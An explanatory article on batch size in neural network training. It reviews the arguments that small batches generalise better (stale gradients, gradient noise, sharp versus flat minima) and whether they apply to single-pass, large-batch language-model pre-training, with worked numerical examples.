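# Small-batch generalisation arguments and large-batch language-model pre-training

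## Batch size, gradient noise and the apparent conflict

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. For each correction, the training program takes some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on them, and moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The person training the network chooses the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each correction. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trace the belief that small batches produce better networks back to at least 1993.

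Most of the evidence for small batches comes from image classifiers. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the normal batch size and report that much larger batches produce networks that do worse on new data. Masters and Luschi (2018), in *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, got their best results with batches of 2 to 32. Developers of large language models appear to do the opposite. They put millions of tokens (words or fragments of words) into each batch during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. According to Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, the conventional wisdom in that field is that small batches make training unstable.

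The papers used to argue for small batches make different claims. Wilson and Martinez (2003) wrote about how fast a network learns from each pass over its data, Keskar and colleagues about the shape of the solution it reaches, Masters and Luschi about test accuracy for a fixed amount of computation, and Smith and various co-authors about the strength of the randomness in training. These claims should be assessed separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

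### The update and its noise

The basic training procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Write θ for the weights, B for the batch size and gᵢ for the gradient of example i, which is the list of slopes of the loss (the numerical measure of error) with respect to each weight. One update is then

θ_new = θ_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Because of the division by B, a bigger batch does not by itself lengthen the average step. Older work often summed the gradients instead, as Masters and Luschi point out, and under that convention a bigger batch at the same learning rate does take a longer step. Language-model developers mostly use Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. Adam too learns about the examples only through the batch gradient, so, as Shallue, Lee and colleagues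 (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, observe of this whole family of methods, the batch size means the same thing for all of them.

Gradient noise is the random difference between the gradient on one batch and the average gradient over all the data. If a single weight has average gradient G, one randomly drawn example gives G + e, where e has mean zero and variance σ². A batch of B independent draws gives G + (e₁ + … + e_B)/B. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum in brackets has variance Bσ². Dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B², so the batch's gradient noise has variance σ²/B. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the same result for all the weights at once, with a covariance matrix in place of σ².

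If G is 1 and the gradients of single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 10, a batch of one gives a gradient that is mostly noise. At a batch size of 100 the noise is typically as large as G, and at 10,000 it is a tenth as large. The variance falls as 1/B, but the typical error falls only as 1/√B, so making the batch 100 times larger reduces it tenfold.

The derivation assumes that examples are drawn independently. Most training programs shuffle the data and sample without replacement, in which case, as McCandlish and colleagues note, the variance is proportional to 1/B − 1/D for a data set of D examples. This is zero when the batch is the whole data set, but only 10% below the 1/B value when the batch is a tenth of the data. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales internal signals using averages over the batch, is harder to account for. It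 makes each image's gradient depend on which other images are in the batch, so changing B also affects training in a way unrelated to the 1/B law.

### Images, sequences and tokens

A batch size of 32 in an image paper is a number of images, while a batch size in the millions in a language-model report is a number of tokens. For an image classifier, one example is one picture with one label. For a language model, one example is a sequence, a stretch of text of fixed length, and the model makes a prediction at practically every token in it. The number of tokens per update is the number of sequences times their length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens in the first phase of training its smaller model, which is 512 × 4,096 = 2,097,152, or about 2.1 million tokens.

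Authors differ over whether to measure batch size in sequences or tokens. When Marek and colleagues train their 30-million-parameter model at "batch size one", each update still covers 512 tokens. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), a batch of 256 means 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, while in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) a batch of 64 means 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 262,000. Some papers give both figures, as *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) does with 512 sequences and roughly 2.1 million tokens.

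Even when the units are clear, no fixed number of tokens is equivalent to one image. The 1/B law assumes independent draws, but the tokens of one news story share a topic, an author and a vocabulary. Their gradients are probably similar, so 4,096 neighbouring tokens may reduce the noise less than 4,096 unrelated ones would. How much this matters in practice is less clear. McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of sequences for a small language model and found that the useful batch size depended mostly on the total number of tokens, which is why they count tokens. However, their standard sequences were only 20 tokens long.

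Tasks also differ in how much the gradient varies from one example to another. For a range of tasks, the same paper estimates the batch size past which adding examples brings rapidly diminishing returns. Averaged over a training run, this is about 900 images for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), 15,000 images for ImageNet (over a million photographs), 100,000 tokens for a collection of English text and more than 8 million frames for the video game Dota 2. A batch of 1,000 images is therefore large for CIFAR-10 but small for ImageNet.

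The ordering changes again when each batch is measured as a fraction of its training set. In the experiments of Keskar and colleagues, the small batch has 256 examples, about one two-hundredth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the large batch is a tenth of the training set. Liu and colleagues use batches of 2.1 million tokens, one three-millionth of the 6.3 trillion tokens in that phase of training, so the language-model batch is by far the smallest of the three.

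### Seeing the data once or many times

An epoch is one complete pass over a fixed training set. The image experiments run for many epochs. Masters and Luschi trained for 82 on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet, so their networks saw each image dozens of times, in some runs shifted or mirrored. This is repeated-data training, which some papers call offline learning. In single-pass training, or online learning, each example appears about once. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compares the two using synthetic images. One network saw 50,000 images 100 times each, and another saw 5 million different images once. Both took the same number of updates with the same batch size, and the only difference was whether the images were new.

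Language-model pre-training usually makes close to a single pass over the data, though some sources can be repeated while others are only partly used. Liu and colleagues changed their data mixture after roughly one pass through the major Japanese collections. Their sampling weights imply that by then the model had trained on Wikipedia and other curated text about twice, and on less than a third of the medium-quality English web pages.

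Whether examples repeat decides which loss the training procedure is actually reducing. For a fixed training set of n examples z₁ to z_n, the training loss is the plain average

L_train(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; z_n)]

where ℓ(θ; z) is the loss on one example z. What people want to be low is the expected loss, L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], the average over everything the source of the data could produce. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers estimate it on held-out data, examples they have kept out of training. With repeated data, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the training loss, and the training loss is only a stand-in for the expected loss. It is a good stand-in at first. Later the network can lower it by memorising particular examples, which does nothing for new ones. In single-pass training every batch is a fresh sample from the source, so the batch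 gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss itself. Gradient noise is then a deviation from the average over the source, and with repeated data it is a deviation from the average over the training set.

### Two meanings of "generalisation gap"

"Generalisation gap" usually means the difference between a model's performance on examples it has seen and on examples it has not, as in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Nakkiran and colleagues likewise define it as test error minus training error. A plainer name for this is the train–test gap. Keskar and colleagues use the same phrase for the large-batch gap, which is the amount by which a large-batch network does worse on test data than a small-batch one. They state that they are not studying the difference between training and testing accuracy. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) follow their usage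 in *Train longer, generalize better*.

Keskar and colleagues trained one of their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with both small and large batches. With small batches, it classified 99.89% of the training images and 80.04% of the test images correctly. With large batches, it classified 99.66% and 77.26% correctly. The train–test gap was therefore 19.85 percentage points with small batches and 22.40 with large batches. The large-batch gap, which is the difference in test accuracy between the two, was 2.78 points.

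In that case both networks had fitted the training set almost perfectly, so the large-batch network's wider train–test gap accounted for nearly all of the large-batch gap. However, a large-batch run that has not progressed far enough in training will do worse on both training and test data, and its train–test gap may be no bigger than the small-batch run's. In single-pass training the train–test gap stays close to zero at any batch size, since every batch is new to the model. A large-batch gap can still appear there, but only because one run has reduced the expected loss further than the other.

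### Three ways to compare batch sizes

Any claim that large batches do worse needs to specify how much training each run gets. Smith and colleagues distinguish three training budgets, and Shallue and colleagues, who reviewed the literature in 2018, knew of no published comparison that used a different one. With equal epochs (for language models, equal tokens), every run processes the same number of examples. With equal steps, every run makes the same number of updates. With unlimited training, each run continues until it stops improving.

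This example compares B = 50 with B = 5,000 on a training set of 50,000 examples. In the first two comparisons, the large-batch run lasts 100 epochs, which is 1,000 updates. In the third, the small-batch run stops improving after 150 epochs and the large-batch run after 400. Those two figures are made up.

| Comparison | Small batch (B = 50) | Large batch (B = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 100,000 updates; 5,000,000 examples | 1,000 updates; 5,000,000 examples |
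| Equal steps | 1,000 updates; 50,000 examples | 1,000 updates; 5,000,000 examples |
| Unlimited training | 150,000 updates; 7,500,000 examples | 4,000 updates; 20,000,000 examples |

The examples columns include repeats. The first row compares the large-batch run with a small-batch run that makes a hundred times as many updates, and the second compares it with one that has processed a hundredth as many examples. The same large-batch run could easily do worse in the first comparison and better in the second. The table equalises steps by cutting the small-batch run short, but researchers do not usually do this. Hoffer and colleagues instead multiply the length of the large-batch run by the ratio of the batch sizes, which in this example would mean 10,000 epochs.

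Masters and Luschi hold the number of epochs equal. Keskar and colleagues set no limit and train until the loss stops falling. It is hard to know when a run has finished, which complicates what sounds like the fairest arrangement. On MNIST, a small and easy set of handwritten digits, Shallue and colleagues needed millions of updates with small batches, or thousands of epochs with large ones, before performance levelled off.

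These budgets mean something different when the data do not repeat. Equal epochs becomes equal tokens, the natural comparison for a developer with a fixed supply of text or computing time. Liu and colleagues' two models had such a budget of 6.3 trillion tokens each, which one used in 3,000,000 updates of 512 sequences and the other in 1,500,000 updates of 1,024. Equal steps is a less natural comparison. With repeated data, it lets the large-batch run go over the same examples more often, but in a single pass it gives that run text that the small-batch run never sees. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) deliberately compares runs at equal steps to separate the effect of noise from that of the amount of computation, so its larger batches come with more fresh data. Unlimited training hardly applies, because language-model developers stop long before the loss levels off.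 Marek and colleagues point out that they do so because the same computation would achieve more in a larger model trained on fewer tokens.

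## Smaller batches learn more from each pass: Wilson and Martinez, Masters and Luschi

Wilson and Martinez (submitted in 2002, cited by later authors as 2003), in *The General Inefficiency of Batch Training for Gradient Descent Learning*, argue that a network needs fewer passes over its data if the training program updates the weights more often. They compare "on-line training", which updates the weights after every example (a batch size of one), with "batch training", which updates them once per epoch (a batch of the whole training set). Later papers use "online learning" to mean single-pass training, but Wilson and Martinez went over the same examples many times with both methods.

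### One long step or many short ones

The gradient changes as the weights move. With a full batch, the program computes every example's gradient at the same starting weights, adds the gradients up and takes one step in a straight line. It can't correct its direction until it has made another pass over all the data. With a batch size of one, the program moves the weights slightly after each example and computes the next example's gradient at the new weights. This path zigzags because the gradient differs from example to example, but it can follow a bend in the loss surface partway through an epoch.

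Masters and Luschi express the same idea as a comparison between n small updates and one update on n times the data. Write r for the number by which the program multiplies each example's gradient before adding it to the weights, and Gⱼ(θ) for the sum of the gradients in the j-th small batch, computed at weights θ. Starting from θ₀, n small updates lead to

θₙ = θ₀ − r × [G₁(θ₀) + G₂(θ₁) + … + Gₙ(θₙ₋₁)]

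and one large update on the same examples leads to

θ_large = θ₀ − r × [G₁(θ₀) + G₂(θ₀) + … + Gₙ(θ₀)]

The large update and the small updates use the same examples and the same r. The only difference is that the large update computes every gradient at θ₀, so most of its gradients are out of date, or "stale", compared with those in the small updates. The two results agree if each example's gradient is about the same at θ₀ as at the later points θ₁ to θₙ₋₁. This approximation is good when r or the batch is small, since the weights then hardly move, but poor early in training, when they move quickly.

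A network with a single weight shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every example has the loss θ²/2, so the gradient is θ and the minimum is at zero. Training starts at θ = 1 with r = 0.1 and a batch size of one. Each small update multiplies the weight by 0.9. Four of them take it to 0.656, close to the 0.6 reached by one update on four examples at once. Thirty small updates take it to 0.04, but one update on thirty examples takes it to −2, further from the minimum than where it started. (One update on ten examples would land exactly on zero, but a real network has many weights and no single step length suits them all.) With r = 0.001, thirty small updates and one update on thirty examples both give 0.970.

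All the examples in this illustration are identical, so there is no gradient noise, and small batches do better only because their gradients are computed at more recent weights. Noise reduces this advantage. Wilson and Martinez point out that if the gradients of all N examples pointed in the same direction, batch size one could make N times as much progress per epoch as the full batch. If the gradients differed so much that the steps mostly cancelled, batch size one would be no faster. Real data lie somewhere in between, and Wilson and Martinez thought that only experiments could show where.

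### Sums, averages and the linear scaling rule

Both equations use the older convention of summing gradients. With averaging, each example's gradient is multiplied by η/B, so r = η/B. If the batch size rises and η stays the same, each example has less influence on the weights. To keep that influence constant, the learning rate must grow in proportion to the batch size. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, call this the linear scaling rule, which they also found in earlier work. For summed gradients, the same rule means keeping the learning rate unchanged.

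Choosing between summing and averaging gradients only rescales the learning rate, but it has misled people. Wilson and Martinez consider 20,000 training examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and a typical gradient of 0.1 per example. Summed over an epoch, these gradients could change a weight by 0.1 × 0.1 × 20,000 = 200, when weights usually start between −1 and 1. A full-batch run therefore needs a far lower learning rate, or an average, which has the same effect. They complain that earlier comparisons almost always gave both methods the same learning rate, set low enough for the full batch. At such a low rate the two methods follow nearly the same path, so researchers concluded that batch size made no difference to speed.

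Masters and Luschi point out that the noise in one update has variance η²σ²/B, which equals r²Bσ², so under the linear scaling rule it grows in proportion to the batch size. They suggest that this is why large batches make training less stable. However, n small updates also accumulate noise. If their errors are independent, the total variance is n × r²Bσ², the same as for one update on nB examples. Smith and colleagues include the noise in their derivation of the rule and reach much the same condition as before, that the n steps together must not move the weights far enough to change the gradients. The more basic problem with a large batch seems to be that all the movement, noisy or not, happens in one step, with no chance to correct it partway.

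Goyal and colleagues say the condition clearly fails at the start of training, where they use a warm-up period of lower learning rates, and for batches beyond a certain size, about 8,000 images in their ImageNet experiments. The rule also needs adjusting for Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When noise dominates, that size falls as 1/√B, so steps lengthen by √B even if the learning rate stays the same. The learning rate therefore only needs to increase by the remaining factor of √B. McCandlish and colleagues give this argument for square-root scaling, but expect the right exponent to lie between a half and one, because Adam's running averages can be slow to adapt.

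### How much faster

Wilson and Martinez tested their argument on 26 small classification tasks from a public collection, with training sets of 42 to 12,000 examples. For each task they trained a network with one hidden layer, both with batch size one and with the full batch. They tried each method at four learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001, with ten random starts per rate, for a total of 2,080 runs. They then picked the best learning rate for each method separately and counted the epochs the method needed to reach its highest accuracy.

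One of the tasks was to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, with 3,386 training examples. At a learning rate of 0.0001, batch-size-one and full-batch training both took about 1,800 epochs to reach 100% accuracy. At a rate of 0.01, training with batch size one reached it in 20 epochs, while full-batch training did no better than chance.

Training with batch size one was on average 20 times faster than full-batch training across all 26 tasks, and over 70 times faster on the five tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks, and the median speed-up was about 8. On two of the five larger tasks, the full-batch runs had not finished after 10,000 epochs, so Wilson and Martinez estimated a speed-up of 100 from the trend.

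They also trained a larger network, with 61,800 weights, to recognise spoken digits from 20,000 examples, this time including intermediate batch sizes. On the 542 words that they used to track progress, a batch size of one reached 96.49% after 27 epochs, and the full batch reached 96.31% after 8,343. The table shows the best setting for each batch size, with accuracy on a separate test set. The number of updates is calculated from the epochs and the batch size.

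| Batch size | Learning rate (summed gradients) | Epochs | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 27 | 540,000 | 96.13% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 27 | 54,000 | 96.13% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 468 | 93,600 | 96.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 5,520 | 110,400 | 96.10% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 8,343 | 8,343 | 96.04% |

The full batch needed about 300 times as many epochs as batch size one but only a sixty-fifth as many updates, which matters if many processors can share the work of each update. Wilson and Martinez concluded that 300 machines in parallel would still be slower than one machine using a batch size of one. Shallue and colleagues reply that the larger batches mostly took fewer steps, so the results do not show that parallel training is slow. The row for batch size 10 supports them. Training at that size took no more epochs than at batch size one and a tenth as many updates, so ten machines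 could in principle have finished almost ten times sooner.

Shallue and colleagues also object that Wilson and Martinez tried only four learning rates, that the best was often the highest or lowest of them, and that they trained different batch sizes to different levels of accuracy. The speech results show how much the last point can matter. With a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 95.76% accuracy in 46 epochs. The table instead lists 468 epochs for that batch size, because a learning rate ten times lower eventually reached 96.68%, a gain of five words out of 542. Wilson and Martinez also ran each setting only once. The direction of the effect is convincing, particularly for the larger training sets, but the size of the speed-ups is unreliable.

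These results don't show that small batches make better networks. On the speech task, the gap between 96.49% and 96.31% is one word. Average best accuracy across the 26 tasks was 86.76% for batch size one and 86.15% for the full batch, but most of that difference comes from the two tasks on which the full-batch runs had not finished. Without those tasks, it is about 0.15 percentage points. Wilson and Martinez report "no apparent difference in accuracy" in their abstract. Masters and Luschi nevertheless cite both this paper and Keskar and colleagues for the statement that small batches improve generalisation and convergence, but Wilson and Martinez's paper supports only the part about convergence.

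### Accuracy for a fixed amount of computation

Masters and Luschi do have evidence on accuracy. They trained several standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has pictures similar to CIFAR-10's in a hundred categories. The CIFAR-100 runs lasted 164 epochs. For each batch size they tried a wide range of learning rates, with r running from 1/4,096 to 1 in the CIFAR experiments. They used SGD without momentum, a common addition that carries part of each earlier step into the next, because the best amount of momentum depends on the batch size.

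The finding that batch sizes of 2 to 32 work best comes mostly from the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, the best sizes were between 16 and 64. Without batch normalisation, the two smaller ResNets did best with batches of 2 or 4. A deeper ResNet, with 32 layers, failed to train on CIFAR-10 with any batch size from 16 to 2,048, whatever the learning rate, but did train with batches of 2, 4 and 8. This was a failure of optimisation rather than generalisation, because the network never learned its training data.

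Masters and Luschi also found that small batches worked over a wider range of r, the learning rate per example. With batch normalisation, the best value of r for the 32-layer network was usable only at batch sizes of 16 or below on CIFAR-10 and 8 or below on CIFAR-100. It matters that they measured the range in r. In the one-weight example above, training diverges once η exceeds 2, whatever the batch size, but the equivalent limit on r is 2/B, which shrinks as the batch grows. Goyal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Bottou and co-authors that likewise suggests a maximum learning rate independent of batch size. Large batches may therefore tolerate the same η as small ones and still be unable to make as much progress per example, which is the relevant measure when every run gets the same number of epochs.

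That choice of budget gave small batches far more updates. Over 82 epochs of CIFAR-10, a batch size of 4 allows 1,025,000 updates and a batch size of 2,048 allows about 2,000. Masters and Luschi tried only one number of epochs for each problem, so their comparison cannot show whether a large-batch network generalises badly or just needs more training. Holding computation fixed is reasonable if computation is what one pays for. It also suited their employer, Graphcore, which made processors designed to run small batches efficiently. In a company post, Masters and Luschi presented the results as a reason to use such hardware.

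Shallue and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, but counted how many updates each batch size needed to reach a fixed error. With plain SGD, doubling the batch halved the number of updates only up to a batch size of 16, the same size at which Masters and Luschi had seen test accuracy begin to fall. Past that point, a larger batch trained for the same number of epochs gets too few updates to reach the same error. When Shallue and colleagues added a form of momentum, the limit rose from 16 to 256. For this network, then, the advantage of very small batches over moderate ones depended heavily on the optimiser.

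Batch normalisation complicates the other results. As Goyal and colleagues point out, changing the batch size then also changes the loss being minimised, so the comparison of n small updates with one large one no longer strictly applies. Masters and Luschi split each batch into smaller groups for normalisation so that they could vary the two sizes separately. Accuracy still generally improved as the overall batch shrank. For a given overall batch, it was usually best with groups of 4 to 8 images on the CIFAR sets and 16 to 64 on ImageNet. Some of the benefit of small batches in networks with batch normalisation may therefore come from normalising over few images, which has nothing to do with stale gradients. The runs without batch normalisation are better evidence for the stale-gradient argument, and their accuracy kept improving down to the smallest batches.

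This complication mostly disappears in language models, which usually normalise each token's signals separately. The derivation of the linear scaling rule in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) works for layer normalisation, which does not mix examples, but breaks down for batch normalisation, especially with very small batches.

### The same argument with fresh data

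The two equations do not depend on examples repeating. Wilson and Martinez considered the limiting case of an infinite training set, where a full-batch run would never take its first step but a run with batch size one would converge as usual. The mechanism should therefore also apply to single-pass training, where it would affect token efficiency. If a batch is so large that its gradients are badly out of date, the model will need more tokens to reach the same loss.

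Some direct evidence supports this. Shallue and colleagues trained a language model on news text for a single epoch and found that, as the batch grew, fewer combinations of learning rate and momentum trained it quickly, much as Masters and Luschi had found with images. Marek and colleagues offer a modern version of the stale-gradient argument, in which large batches need long steps, which use the slope at one point to predict the loss far away. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the benefits of small batches in single-pass training are "strictly computational", the kind of benefit Wilson and Martinez described.

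The smallest batch is not always best. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on models that learn to restore corrupted text, using less than one pass over the data. For a given number of training tokens, there was a best batch size, which grew almost in proportion to the number of tokens and was well above one sequence in long runs. The paper mentions Masters and Luschi among the apparently conflicting results, and attributes the conflict to such work assuming many passes over a fixed data set and a regularising effect of noise. This explanation is incomplete because, although Masters and Luschi did use many passes, the stale-gradient argument doesn't assume either many passes or a regularising effect.

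Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, point to the optimiser instead. They use upper bounds on how far training can be from finished after T tokens. For plain SGD with a well-chosen learning rate, the bound depends on T but not on the batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates, but each update is noisier, and the two effects cancel. This fits the speech experiment, where batches of 1 and 10 needed the same number of epochs. The effects can cancel only while the learning rate can rise with the batch size, and stale gradients limit how far it can rise.

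For a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by a fixed distance, the bound is roughly

a × B/(ηT) + b/√B + c × η

where a, b and c are constants. A larger batch raises the first term, because it leaves fewer updates, and lowers the second, which is noise that further training at the same settings does not remove. The best batch size is one in short runs and then grows as √T. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also fits its language-model results with a formula that allows a best batch size above one, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) confirms the other side of the trade-off, that too large a batch wastes tokens. The penalty for very small batches may partly reflect fixed optimiser settings, however. In the analysis by Shulgin and colleagues, adjusting momentum to the length of the run lets any fixed batch size improve with more tokens at the same rate as the best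 one.

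## Gradient noise and flat minima: Keskar et al.

Stale gradients explain why a large-batch run makes less progress per epoch, but not why the finished network, which classifies nearly all its training images correctly, does worse on new images than one trained with small batches. Keskar et al. concluded that this happens because the two networks end up in differently shaped parts of the loss surface.

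The training loss of a large network has many minima, points where no small change to the weights lowers it. Around a flat minimum the loss stays low when the weights move slightly, and around a sharp one it rises steeply. Keskar and colleagues propose that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they reach one flat enough that the noise no longer pushes them out. A larger batch produces less noise, so the weights stay in a sharp minimum near where they started. The network fits its training data there but does worse on test data. Larger batches reduce noise by the 1/B law, but Keskar and colleagues still needed evidence that low noise leads to sharp minima and that sharp minima cause poor test accuracy.

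An example with a single weight shows how noise could have this effect. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 10. Noise then moves the weight by about 1/√B per update, which is 0.1 at a batch size of 100 and 0.01 at 10,000. If a valley extends only 0.1 to either side of its lowest point, noise at a batch size of 100 could push the weight out in one or two updates. At 10,000, escaping would take a long series of errors in the same direction, against a slope that pushes the weight back each time. If the valley were ten times as wide, the noise would probably be too small to push the weight out even at a batch size of 100.

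The usual argument for why sharp minima do worse on new data is that the training loss and the expected loss are similar surfaces, slightly shifted from each other. Suppose the training loss near a minimum is aθ²/2, and the expected loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. Training leaves θ at zero, where the expected loss is a × 0.1²/2 above its minimum. That is 0.005 in a flat valley with a = 1 but 0.5 in a sharp one with a = 100. Keskar and colleagues also argue from information theory that a point in a flat valley can be specified accurately enough with fewer digits, and that models with shorter descriptions should generalise better.

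### Six networks and two batch sizes

Keskar and colleagues trained two fully connected networks, one on MNIST and one on the speech dataset TIMIT, and four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The small batch was 256 examples, and the large batch was a tenth of the training set, or 5,000 images for the CIFAR sets and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. They used Adam for both batch sizes, started each network from five random sets of weights and trained until the loss stopped improving. Other optimisers gave similar results with large batches. All six networks had batch normalisation, so the batch size may also have affected accuracy in ways unrelated to gradient noise.

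To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. Write f for the training loss, x for the final weights and y for a change to them. Their measure is

sharpness = 100 × [max f(x + y) − f(x)] / [1 + f(x)]

where the maximum is over changes that move each weight xᵢ by at most ε × (|xᵢ| + 1). With ε = 0.001, for example, a weight of 2 can move by up to 0.003. If the training loss is close to zero, a sharpness of 700 means that it can rise to about 7 somewhere in the box. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so they used ten steps of an optimisation algorithm to approximate it.

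The table gives averages over the five starts, with the small-batch figure first and sharpness at ε = 0.001.

| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow (C1) | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 28.6 / 707 |
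| CIFAR-10, deep (C2) | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow (C3) | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 29.9 / 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep (C4) | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 12.8 / 422 |

In every case the large-batch network was sharper and less accurate on test data. Keskar and colleagues also searched only random 100-dimensional slices of the box, in case the full search had picked out a few unrepresentative directions, and the large-batch network was again sharper. For C1, sharpness in these slices was 2.2 with small batches and 137 with large ones. Even so, the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only a small share of directions, about 5% in their example.

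The increase in sharpness is a poor guide to the drop in accuracy. The large-batch MNIST network was about 170 times sharper than the small-batch one and lost 0.22 percentage points, while the large-batch C3 network was only 9 times sharper and lost 3.13 points. This comparison is rough because different networks have different loss surfaces, but it gives no sign of a simple relationship.

Keskar and colleagues tested the idea of escape more directly by starting large-batch training from small-batch weights. They trained a network with a batch size of 256 for 100 epochs, saved its weights after each epoch, and then trained from each set of weights with large batches for another 100 epochs. Large-batch runs that started after only a few small-batch epochs still ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy. Runs that started after more small-batch epochs ended in flatter minima and had better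 test accuracy. The researchers inferred that a large-batch run can settle into a flat minimum once small-batch training has reached the right region.

They also found that small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times further from its starting weights, which fits the idea that noise helps it explore. But small-batch training also makes many more updates per epoch, so neither the warm starts nor the distances can separate the effect of noise from that of extra updates.

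Some of Keskar and colleagues' other results count against the claim that sharp minima cause poor test accuracy. When they shifted, rotated and mirrored the training images, the large-batch versions of the two deep networks matched or passed the small-batch versions, reaching 90.26% against 89.82% on CIFAR-10 and 65.88% against 63.05% on CIFAR-100. The sharpness of the large-batch versions was still 469 and 271, respectively. They also tried a method that makes several small adjustments on each batch before moving to the next. It raised the large-batch speech network's test accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, but its sharpness also rose, from 311 to 928. They describe these methods as partial remedies because the minima remained sharp, but the results suggest that a network's test accuracy can improve without its minimum becoming flatter.

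### Overfitting and what the argument assumes

Keskar and colleagues say that overfitting does not cause the large-batch gap. They use "overfitting" to mean that test accuracy peaks and then declines as the network learns peculiarities of its training data. They plot accuracy over time for C1 and the speech network and find no such decline, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

"Overfitting" is also used more broadly, for a network that does much better on its training data than on new data. Five of the six networks overfit in this sense, some severely. C4 classified over 99% of its training images correctly with either batch size, but its train–test gap was 36 points with small batches and 42 with large ones. Keskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of network, but their sharp-minima explanation depends on training loss and expected loss being different. If they were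 the same function, two minima with equal training loss would also have equal expected loss, however sharp they were.

The argument assumes a fixed training set, because the mismatch between the two surfaces comes from training on a limited sample. In the one-weight example, more data would reduce the shift of 0.1 and therefore the extra test loss in a sharp valley. The argument also assumes that training runs for enough epochs to fit the data almost perfectly, and that many near-perfect fits exist, some of which generalise better than others.

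Single-pass pre-training of language models doesn't meet these conditions. It has almost no train–test gap, so sharpness could not reduce test accuracy by widening that gap. Gradient noise might still affect where training ends, as Vyas and colleagues' single-pass experiments can help to show.

### Rescaling and later tests of sharpness

Even for repeated-data training, it is unclear whether flatness makes a network generalise better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that one can make a network much sharper without changing what it computes. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so one can multiply the weights before a ReLU by any positive number and divide the weights after it by the same number without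 changing the network's output.

A network with two weights, a and b, that computes b × max(0, a × x) gives the same output for every x whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. If the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, both settings have a loss of zero. Raising b by 0.1 changes ab to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005 with the first setting. With the second, ab becomes 2 and the loss 0.5. At these minima, the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second.

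Increasing a further, and reducing b to match, raises the curvature without limit. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp, where sharpness means the largest curvature. Defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, since every minimum is then infinitely flat. The objection also applies to Keskar and colleagues' measure when the search uses the whole box, although Dinh and colleagues could not show the same for random slices.

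Keskar and colleagues' box partly adjusts for the size of each weight. In the two-weight example, the second setting is about 9 times as sharp as the first by their measure, compared with 50 times by curvature. But even a tiny weight can move by ε within the box, so more extreme rescaling can still raise the measure without limit.

This rules out sharpness as a complete explanation of test accuracy, since networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Sharpness could still be a useful predictor, because ordinary training might rarely produce such lopsided weights. Smith and Le replied that a Bayesian measure, which combines curvature with prior assumptions about the weights, does not change under rescaling. Other researchers have redefined sharpness. "Adaptive sharpness" lets each weight move only in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 10% gives ab = 1.21 in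 either version of the example, so the two versions are equally sharp by this measure.

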